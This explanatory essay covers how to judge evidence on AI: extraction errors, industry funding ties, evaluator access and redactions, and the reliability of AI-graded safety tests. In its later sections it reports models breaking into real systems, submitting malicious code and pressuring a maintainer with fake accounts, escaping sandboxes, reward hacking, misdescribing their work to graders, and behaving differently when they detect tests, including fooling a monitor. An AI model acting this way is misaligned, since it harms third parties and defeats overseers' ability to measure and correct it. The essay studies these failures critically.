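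Extraction errors can do more harm. If a model mistakes the standard error for the standard deviation in a study with 30 students per group, an effect of 0.20 becomes 1.10. If this happens in five of 50 equally weighted studies, the average rises from 0.20 to 0.29. Other meta-analyses that use the same model may share the error.

Having a person check a model's work is a partial safeguard. Macnamara warns that people tend to accept a computer's answer even when it is worse than an expert's, and that they may stop looking for information the model did not show them. A model given only the main article may miss a correction or an excluded group described in a supplement. Reviewers who reword a prompt until the model agrees with them lose the benefit of a second opinion.

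AI could fill gaps in human methods. In the programming meta-analysis, one person screened 8,425 titles and abstracts alone. A model could have screened the same list separately, and a person could have decided on each disagreement. The model's mistakes would then mostly waste time, because a relevant study would be excluded without a second look only if both the first screener and the model had missed it.

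*Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) has the kind of AI-use statement that a meta-analysis needs. The researchers state that they used AI to improve the language and debug code, but not to select studies, code data or make analytical decisions. When a meta-analysis did use AI to extract results, readers should look for a comparison with human extraction on a random sample of studies, reported separately for effect sizes, standard deviations and sample sizes. If there is none, they can spend an afternoon checking the papers with the five largest effect sizes in the published data, since errors that inflate effects tend to be concentrated there.

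## Checking who paid, who held the data and who could stop publication

Checking every figure in a meta-analysis will not reveal a trial that a company ran and never published. To judge that risk, a reader has to look at the people and companies behind a study and what they had the power to do.

A researcher has a conflict of interest when others rely on the researcher's judgement and some interest tends to make that judgement less reliable. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) use a similar definition in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* and add that having a conflict does not imply acting on it. An AI company employee who studies the company's product has a conflict even if every number in the paper is right.

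### How a company can affect a result

Funding can change a field's findings without making any researcher less honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers whose methods tend to give results it likes. Suppose half the researchers who study AI tutors use short tests that show an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations, and half use end-of-year exams that show 0.10. If each researcher runs one trial, the average across trials is 0.20. If company funding lets each researcher in the first half run three trials while the others still run one, the average rises to 0.25.

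Employment gives a company more direct control over research, because staff usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. Holding the data also gives a company control. Four Meta employees told the US Congress that the company had hidden research on children's safety and deleted evidence. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without Meta's records.

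A company can also choose the question and the standard of proof. Meta researchers used a lenient threshold, p < 0.1, in a study of benefits to users' well-being. Research collaborations on the 2020 American election instead corrected for the number of outcomes tested. In one of them, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump. The p-value was 0.015 before the correction and 0.076 after it, so the result did not count as significant, though it would have passed the well-being study's threshold either way. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, but a reader comparing the two findings needs to know that the stricter test was applied to the possible harm.

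In research on AI, the company may also supply the model used for measurement, as when Anthropic had Claude estimate how much time Claude had saved. A funding statement does not reveal this tie. Even if a university team pays full price for a model, the model still has whatever tendencies its maker trained into it. In the imaginary trial of an AI maths tutor, the risk is greatest if one company's model both teaches the pupils and marks their tests.

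### How common industry ties are

The most detailed measurements come from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received funding from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted only ties within the period covered by each journal's disclosure rules, which ranged from three to five years.

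They found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed any tie to industry, even in the acknowledgements. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

The 49% includes some weak ties, such as a paper about Facebook where one of its many authors had recently worked with a Google employee on something else. But the search also missed many strong ones. When the researchers compared editors' CVs with public records, they found that the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

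Ties were also common among the people who decide what gets published. About a third of the 80 academic editors had one, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whom journals named. None of these ties appeared in the published papers, though reviewers may have told the editor privately. If 30% of all reviewers have a tie, the chance that at least one of a paper's two reviewers does is 1 − 0.70², or 51%. Using similar reasoning, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with a tie. The estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who agreed to be named.

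Papers with ties to industry got about twice as much attention as others in citations, news stories and policy documents. They were more common in research on why users share false news, and rarer in research on how platforms work. That fits the suspicion that companies direct attention towards their users' behaviour, but companies may instead support people who were already interested in those topics.

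The researchers disclose that one of them worked on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 and that two belong to a centre that has received Microsoft funding. They did not release their data because readers could identify the individuals in it, so anyone who wants to check the 49% figure has to repeat the search.

For AI itself, Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the field that produced LLMs. Between 2000 and 2024, 28% had at least one author who worked for a company, and in 2024 more than a third did. Papers list their authors' employers, but grants, consulting and shares are harder to see, and the field's main association did not require authors to declare them. The 28% covers only employment, so it isn't comparable with the 49% for social media, which includes funding and past collaboration.

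### Whether ties change the findings

Both studies show that AI and other technology companies have ties to the research. Neither compared the results of industry-linked papers with those of independent ones, so they don't show that industry-linked papers report larger effects. Both leave that comparison to future research.

The evidence that results tend to favour sponsors' interests comes from other fields. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a review in which drug companies' studies tended to favour their products. They also cite an analysis of nutrition research in which the odds of a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion were seven times as high in studies funded entirely by industry as in studies without such funding. If half of independent studies favoured a product, seven in eight industry-funded studies would.

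Drug research is only an analogy for AI research, where the direction of bias is harder to guess. A drug company wants its drug to work. An AI company may gain from a high estimate of how much work its model can do, because customers will pay for a capable model, but it may lose if voters conclude that the model will take their jobs. A finding that a model is dangerously capable can attract both regulators and investors. Readers therefore cannot apply a standard discount to results from industry.

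A direct test would compare the average effect in industry-linked trials with the average in the rest. It would need many trials, because their results differ so much for other reasons. Take the 37 trials of AI in mathematics teaching that Strohmaier and colleagues pooled, whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.42, and suppose that half had industry ties. With an average of about 160 participants per trial, the standard error of the difference would be:

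√(2 × (0.42² + 0.16²) / 18) ≈ 0.15

Only a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations or more would be statistically significant. That is more than half the average effect in those trials, so sponsors could inflate results by a third without the comparison showing it.

### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, such as job losses. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), *WIRED* relied on anonymous sources and linked the departures of at least two employees to the issue. One was the economics researcher Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing rigorous research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

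OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and that the team studied AI's benefits and possible disruption. The chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that a company that releases AI is also expected to take responsibility for the outcomes.

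The accusation has some support from Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI and said on leaving in October 2024 that it had become hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team, which included an economic research group, and moving its staff elsewhere. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats *WIRED*'s report that Chatterji answers to the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, a veteran of political damage control.

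But neither account identifies a finished paper that OpenAI withheld or a number that it changed. Friedlander's point about expansion doesn't rule out withholding, since a larger team can publish more and still hold back unwelcome results. OpenAI could decide which findings to release. Its published estimate that AI saves workers 40 to 60 minutes a day may be as good as its method allows, but readers should not assume that its published papers are a fair sample of what its economists found.

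Sometimes the method is a bigger problem than the sponsor. In November 2026 OpenAI's economic research team reported on a pilot with more than 1,800 researchers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), those surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. OpenAI published the figure alongside plans to give more researchers free access to ChatGPT. An independent university asking the same question would have got much the same answer, because the participants were making the kind of guess that the programmers in METR's first trial got wrong.

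### Trials that companies run in schools

Google and Eedi together ran the British trial of Google's tutoring model, in which 165 pupils used Eedi's platform. This gave the two companies a lot of control over the study, but an outside team could hardly have done it alone, because only the companies could put the model into Eedi's chats and record each draft that a human tutor approved or changed.

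Outsiders can still answer many questions about learning without a company's help, as Contractor and Reyes did by letting students choose their own AI tools. For a product on sale, researchers need the company mainly for its message logs, random assignment inside the app and unreleased versions. If a company says nobody else could have run its trial, it may be right about collecting the logs, but outsiders might still have been able to give students the exam.

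Registering a trial in advance protects against only some bias. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that companies can try out designs privately and register the one that worked. Suppose an education company pilots its tutor with four different tests and picks the one with the largest gain. If that gain was luck, the registered trial will probably produce a smaller one. But if the test resembles the tutor's exercises, the registered trial will show the inflated gain again. The best protection is an exam that somebody else wrote for another purpose, such as the GCSE papers that British pupils sit anyway.

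### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Safety researchers face the same problem, because the company that built a new model holds the most important evidence about it. In autumn 2026, two companies gave outsiders access under published terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started receiving "employee-like access". The six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

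METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that report, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. This may be because the work had begun in August. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can use that range as expert testimony, but they cannot check most of the reasoning behind it.

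Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a legitimate reason, but it may lead Anthropic to remove more of the evidence that research has sped up than of the evidence that it hasn't. Evidence of a speedup often shows how it happened, which a rival would want to know, while evidence of no change is less useful to a rival.

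Anthropic produced public and private versions of an earlier report. The public version, released in August, described a significant speed-up of the company's research from AI, but less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but left out how close it was to twofold.

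OpenAI's terms are narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, lists METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay of a few months matters because a newer model may have replaced the tested one by then.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more detail:

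| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six staff, similar tools to Anthropic's own risk teams | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| What the company can remove | Material in set categories | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
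| What the evaluator can say about it | Whether a redaction was justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests OpenAI declined |

Two of OpenAI's restrictions could change what the public learns. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include its newest ones, though the board's safety committee will get the full findings. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Apollo Research can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, and readers should look for such statements.

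OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce states that its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. These conversations matter because evaluators learn from them what to look for. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

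All this access is voluntary. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. A company that picks its own evaluators could in principle pick lenient ones, much as a sponsor can choose which researchers to fund.

### Critics, evaluators and sellers of tools

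People who check AI companies have interests too. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its October assessment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The company being assessed therefore supplied some of the tools for analysing the evidence.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties would usually have to step aside from an audit, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

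METR's record is the best evidence on the other side. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Other evidence still led METR to agree that the risk was very low. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would not have published either criticism. METR could still be lenient in milder ways, because it needs companies' goodwill for access. But it also has a reason to find risk, since an organisation that studies catastrophic risk gets more attention when it finds some.

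Commercial interests are easier to identify. Pangram published its estimate of AI-written reviews in a post promoting the kind of software it sells. Apollo Research promotes its tool, Watcher, on the page announcing its work at OpenAI. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. But he also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a sale to OpenAI for over $5 billion, which would be surprising if Goodfire simply wanted OpenAI's money.

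A source's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not refute it. Cunningham's current job at METR, which assesses OpenAI, does not make the account of OpenAI's economic research false. Independent tests supported Pangram's figures for purely human writing but not for writing that a model had polished, so a reader would have been wrong to dismiss the figures because the company had a product to sell, or to trust them outright.

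### Questions to put to any study

1. Who has paid, employed or worked with the authors in the past five years? A declaration of no competing interests is weak evidence, so for an important study it is worth reading the authors' CVs and recent acknowledgements.

2. Who chose the outcome, and had the company already tried it in private? Authors can answer this in a sentence, and a registered plan alone does not.

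3. Can anyone outside the company analyse the raw data? If privacy prevents publication, an independent researcher with access to the records is the next best thing.

4. Whose model did the measuring? If its maker gains from the result, look for the same measurement by people or by a recorded outcome such as an exam score.

5. Who could delay, cut or stop the publication, and did they? METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four AI companies, gives a useful kind of answer. It states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing else that was important to its conclusions.

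6. How large would the bias have to be to change the decision? Suppose a company reports that its tutor raises scores by 0.30 standard deviations, and a school would buy it for a gain of 0.10 or more. The estimate would have to be more than 0.20 too high to make the purchase a mistake. A marking model that adds 0.10 would not be enough, but a test written around the tutor's own exercises could be.

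## Checking safety tests that AI helps to build, run and grade

Even an evaluator who works inside an AI company has to rely on safety tests, and AI models now help to write, run and grade those tests.

### Where models take part

Anthropic describes one such test in detail in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the new model's abilities and risks. The company started with about 2,100 scenario descriptions, largely written by hand. An investigator model turned them into live sessions with Mythos 5.1. It set the instructions, played the user and simulated the results of tools, though it could also give Mythos 5.1 real tools on an isolated computer. A judge model then read about 4,100 sessions and scored each on several dozen kinds of behaviour, from helping with misuse to inventing facts. An older model, Mythos 5, acted as both investigator and judge.

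Models can also repair the test software and comment on the report. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude.

| Stage | What a model can do | How its mistakes could affect the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing scenarios | Suggest situations to test | The test leaves out a dangerous situation |
| Playing the user | Write messages and invent tool results | The situation looks artificial, and the tested model behaves differently |
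| Grading | Decide which responses are harmful | The reported rate is too high or too low |
| Fixing the software | Find and repair bugs | Failed runs count as safe, or two models face different tests |
| Drafting the report | Summarise the results | The summary claims more than the numbers support |

The judge scores every session on every behaviour, even ones that are unlikely to come up, so a model's average score depends on the mix of scenarios. Suppose a model scores 6 out of 10 for bad financial advice in the 2% of sessions about money, and 1 in the rest. Its average is 1.1. If twice as many sessions were about money, the average would be 1.2, even though the model's behaviour hadn't changed. For this reason, Anthropic treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

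The case for using AI is that no human team could cover as much. If the judge scores 30 behaviours, 4,100 sessions produce 123,000 scores for each model. The advantage is even larger when a company searches old records. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfiguration had given them internet access. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing those at five minutes each would take one person about 380 years of full-time work.

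Claude's review found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to test a search well. A search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 16. An earlier AI search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. The fourth incident was in that batch, which Anthropic noticed only while gathering transcripts for METR.

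### How a judge's mistakes change a reported rate

Harmful responses are usually rare, so even a small share of false alarms can outnumber them. Suppose a model gives 10,000 responses and 0.5% of them are harmful. A judge catches 80% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
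| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The judge flags about 2.4% of responses as harmful, nearly five times the true rate, and about five in six of those flags are false. Its accuracy is 97.9%, lower than the 99.5% a judge would get by passing every response. The false alarms also hide progress, because if the developer halved the number of harmful responses, the reported rate would fall only from 2.4% to 2.2%.

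Someone who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (share of harmful responses caught − false-positive rate)

This gives (2.39 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 0.5%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate is really 2.2%, the true rate is about 0.24%, and if it is 1.8%, the true rate is about 0.75%. People would have to read nearly 20,000 harmless responses to know the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. A validation sample therefore works well for common labels but requires a lot of reading for rare harms.

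Having people read everything the judge flags takes much less work. At two minutes each, one person can check all 239 flagged responses in about a day and remove the 199 false alarms. The ten harmful responses the judge missed are harder to find. If a person reads 300 of the passed responses and finds nothing harmful, up to 1% of all passed responses, or about 98, could still be harmful. A better way to measure misses is to give the judge responses that people already know are harmful. With 200 of them, a measured catch rate of 80% is accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

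Some judges raise far fewer false alarms than the one in the example. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 look for cheating that earned a reward during the training of Mythos 5.1, it flagged about 0.06% of episodes on a large set of coding tasks. That figure includes any false alarms, so the judge cannot have wrongly flagged much more than 0.06% of the honest episodes, though it may have missed many real cases. The rate also depends heavily on the definition of cheating. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with recent models, the judge flagged attempts to cheat, rewarded or not, in roughly 20% of episodes. Anyone who quotes a cheating rate needs to say whether it counts all attempts or only those that earned a reward.

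### How far a judge can be trusted with its own family

An AI judge may favour text by the same model or by another model from the same company. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested whether Claude models gave transcripts higher scores when told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the card, the bias was under 0.2 points on a 10-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, clearly favoured Claude, and Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

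A bias of 0.2 points matters only if the differences between models are about that small. It largely cancels out when all the models compared are Claude models, but it would not if Claude were compared with a rival. In the audit of Mythos 5.1, the judge, Mythos 5, was also one of the models compared. It gave itself a worse score than Mythos 5.1 on overall misbehaviour, so a preference for its own work can't explain that result.

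The test of favouritism only measures how a judge's grades change with the label saying who wrote a response, so it cannot detect errors that the models share. If two models learned from similar training that some harmful answer is acceptable, one will give the answer and the other, as judge, will pass it, whoever it thinks wrote it. Only a person or a quite different model is likely to catch such an error. Human graders could read a sample of the responses, but it would have to include some that the judge passed.

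The tested model can also influence the judge. Anthropic tried a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning, on the transcript of its worst incident. In that incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. The monitor treated this claim as true and missed the incident, though it caught the other incidents.

People can be misled in the same way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice reports that the graders in a test of cheating correctly flagged some of Fable 5.2's work, but on a quick reading the flags looked like bugs in the graders. The model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code. A person who checked the flags only by skimming the model's explanation could have removed correct ones.

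### The fall from 39% to 3.1%

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain a model's actions. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. These percentages do not show how Anthropic graded the runs. An automatic log of the files a model opened would contain few errors, but a model that read transcripts and judged what counted as "outside" could make more.

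The effect of possible grading errors is easy to calculate:

| Model | Reported | True rate if the judge catches 80% and wrongly flags 2% | True rate if it catches 80% and wrongly flags none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 1.7% | 4.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 47% | 49% |

The gap between Mythos 5 and the two newer models remains in both cases. False alarms could not explain it unless the judge treated the models very differently, because a judge that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless runs would have reported more than 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Missed cases could explain it only if the judge missed about 92% of the behaviour in Mythos 5.2 that it would have caught in Mythos 5. Errors can depend on a model's reasoning, as the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's account shows, but an error this large is unlikely, especially if the grading used file records.

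The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to interpret. Even with perfect grading, Anthropic would need about 60,000 scenarios per model for a 0.2-point difference to be statistically significant. A judge whose false-positive rate differed by 0.2 points between the models could also create or hide the gap. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests. That claim is well supported as a comparison with Mythos 5, but not with Opus 5.5.

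### Models that recognise tests

Even a correctly graded test shows only how a model behaves during that test, and the model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported the results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as intended.

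Suspicion did not necessarily change the model's behaviour in those 96% of cases. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude allow it to mention that it may be in a test, but ask it to behave as if the consequences may be real. Anthropic also had a judge look for cases in which signals inside the model linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice. The judge found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company barely estimates how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without those estimates, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the other results.

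In the worst case, a model's ability to recognize a safety test could make the test almost useless. Suppose a model misuses credentials in 10% of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of 5,000 test runs, the measured rate is 0.04 × 10%, or 0.4%. Excluding those runs would not help much, because only 200 would remain, and they would probably be the ones that least resemble tests.

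There is some evidence that recognition does change behaviour. peralice gave two models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards against misuse. If suspicion had lowered the sandbox result in the same proportion, the 3.1% would have been about 15% without suspicion. That is still well below the 39% for Mythos 5, so some of the improvement would probably remain. The calculation is rough because it relies on one task and an experiment that took a couple of days.

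Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite bias at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six behaved worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

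The two findings may be compatible. The line in peralice's experiment stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which strongly hinted at the test's purpose as well as warning that a test was under way. If the effect depends on a model's guess about that purpose, a correction that assumes tests always make models look better than they are could worsen an estimate. Comparing test results with similar decisions in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen do, is better than guessing, but it can only cover situations that have already come up in use.

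The same uncertainty affects a dispute about Mythos 5. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it (AISI, 2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. Newer models did better in later tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the newer models were better trained or recognized that they were being tested.

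In Anthropic's simulation of its own worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took harmful actions only after their output had correctly identified the environment as simulated. They might take fewer harmful actions in a real environment, so the simulation is inconclusive.

However, a model's statement that nothing is real is a weak excuse for bad behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of a failure whether or not the model calls the setting simulated. Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support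 this. When researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

Other companies' models also recognise tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones within a few months. For AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), researchers interviewed 25 experts, who disagreed on whether staged temptations are meaningful evidence at all. On the evidence so far, a bad result in such a test deserves more weight than a good one, though a good result counts for more if the model behaves similarly in real use.

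### Test questions and answers that leak

Tests of ability have a related problem, because a model may have seen the questions before. If it gets every leaked question right:

measured score = true score + share of questions leaked × (100% − true score)

If a model's true score is 50%, but a fifth of the questions leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right, its measured score is 60%. This makes the model look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous knowledge. Leaked questions can also make a model look safer than it is in a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, because it may refuse the requests it saw in training but answer new ones.

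Keeping a test's questions out of the training data does not always stop a model from getting the answers. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that BrowseComp answers have leaked into academic papers, blog posts and software discussions, where a model can come across them while it searches. In some cases Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way reflects some ability, but not the one BrowseComp is meant to measure.

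Test authors can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find those files and filter them out of training data. This filter misses answers that somebody has copied into a blog post without the string. A more reliable check is to write new questions of the same difficulty and keep them private. If a model scores 70% on the published questions and 55% on the new ones, the 15-point gap is a reasonable estimate of how much leakage has raised its score. People should confirm that the difficulty matches, especially if a model wrote the new questions.

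### Models that work on their own tests

Anthropic disclosed in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that, under time pressure, it had used the model to debug the model's own evaluation software. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the software that measures it.

A model could distort a safety test without bad intentions. Suppose a test program keeps crashing, and the model fixes it by recording each crashed run as "no harm found". If unsafe runs tend to be long and half of them crash, a true rate of 6% unsafe runs would be reported as 3%. A tired engineer could make the same mistake, and in either case the remedy is for somebody else to read the change and rerun the old version. But a model can change much more code than a person has time to read.

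By September, according to its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had given the main roles in the behavioural audit to an older model. This lowers the risk that a model protects itself, but older models can miss problems that newer ones find. Before training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had used older, less capable models to check some of the computer-use tasks for that training. They missed flaws that Mythos 5.1 later exploited, and an audit found that around half of these tasks either rewarded exploiting flaws or made it possible. Anthropic has since found that weaker models catch more of the flaws when given much more computing time and better instructions. Those tasks were for training, but tests built on similar software can have the same flaws.

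Fixing a test can also spoil a comparison between models. In one of thousands of trials at an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a flaw in the test software to retrieve files from outside its sandbox, as Fable 5 had done earlier. The partner fixed the flaw before testing Opus 5. Opus 5's clean record on that test doesn't show that it is safer, because it never had the same opportunity.

Claude's review of the August risk report calls for similar care. If Claude points out a gap in the argument, people can check whether the gap is real. Claude's approval is much less useful, because a flaw in the model could affect both the behaviour under review and the review itself.

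### What people still need to check

People have to decide which situations a test must include. Anthropic's pre-release audit did not warn of misbehaviour as serious as that in the four incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Even a perfect judge could not have made up for that omission. Anthropic has since added such an exercise, and it lists other weak spots, including very long tasks, groups of models working together and languages other than English.

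People also need to read full transcripts, including some that no judge flagged. Anthropic found through manual review that some of the computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. Reviewers need to check what the model did as well as the reasons it gave. In July, Anthropic said that Claude had apparently attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a fuller investigation, the company concluded that it should not have made such a strong claim based on what the model had said about itself.

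Outsiders can check a company's conclusions only against the material they have. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on the company's internal report. They could assess whether the argument was coherent, but not whether a judge had graded a transcript correctly. METR (2026) did use Mythos 5.2 before its release, along with a questionnaire and an interview, but only to assess the model's ability to do AI research. Checking the sandbox figures would require the transcripts or file records. A random sample of a few hundred runs from each model would be enough to confirm a gap as large as the one between 39% and 3.1%.

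Someone also has to decide in advance what result would count as unsafe. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts Anthropic's judgement that the model stays below its next threshold for biological risk, but complains that the company has not made clear what score would have crossed it. In one exercise behind that judgement, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model, which is another guess about work without AI. A group that did the same exercise without the model would give a firmer answer, and a threshold set beforehand would show whether the result counted as unsafe.

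## Using the evidence in a forecast

Even a sound study shows only what AI did for certain people on certain tasks. A forecaster predicting a whole country's productivity also has to estimate how much other work resembles those tasks and how many people will use AI for it.

### From one task to a whole economy

The simplest method multiplies four numbers:

share of working time saved = share of time spent on tasks AI can help with × share of that work done with AI × success rate × time saved per success

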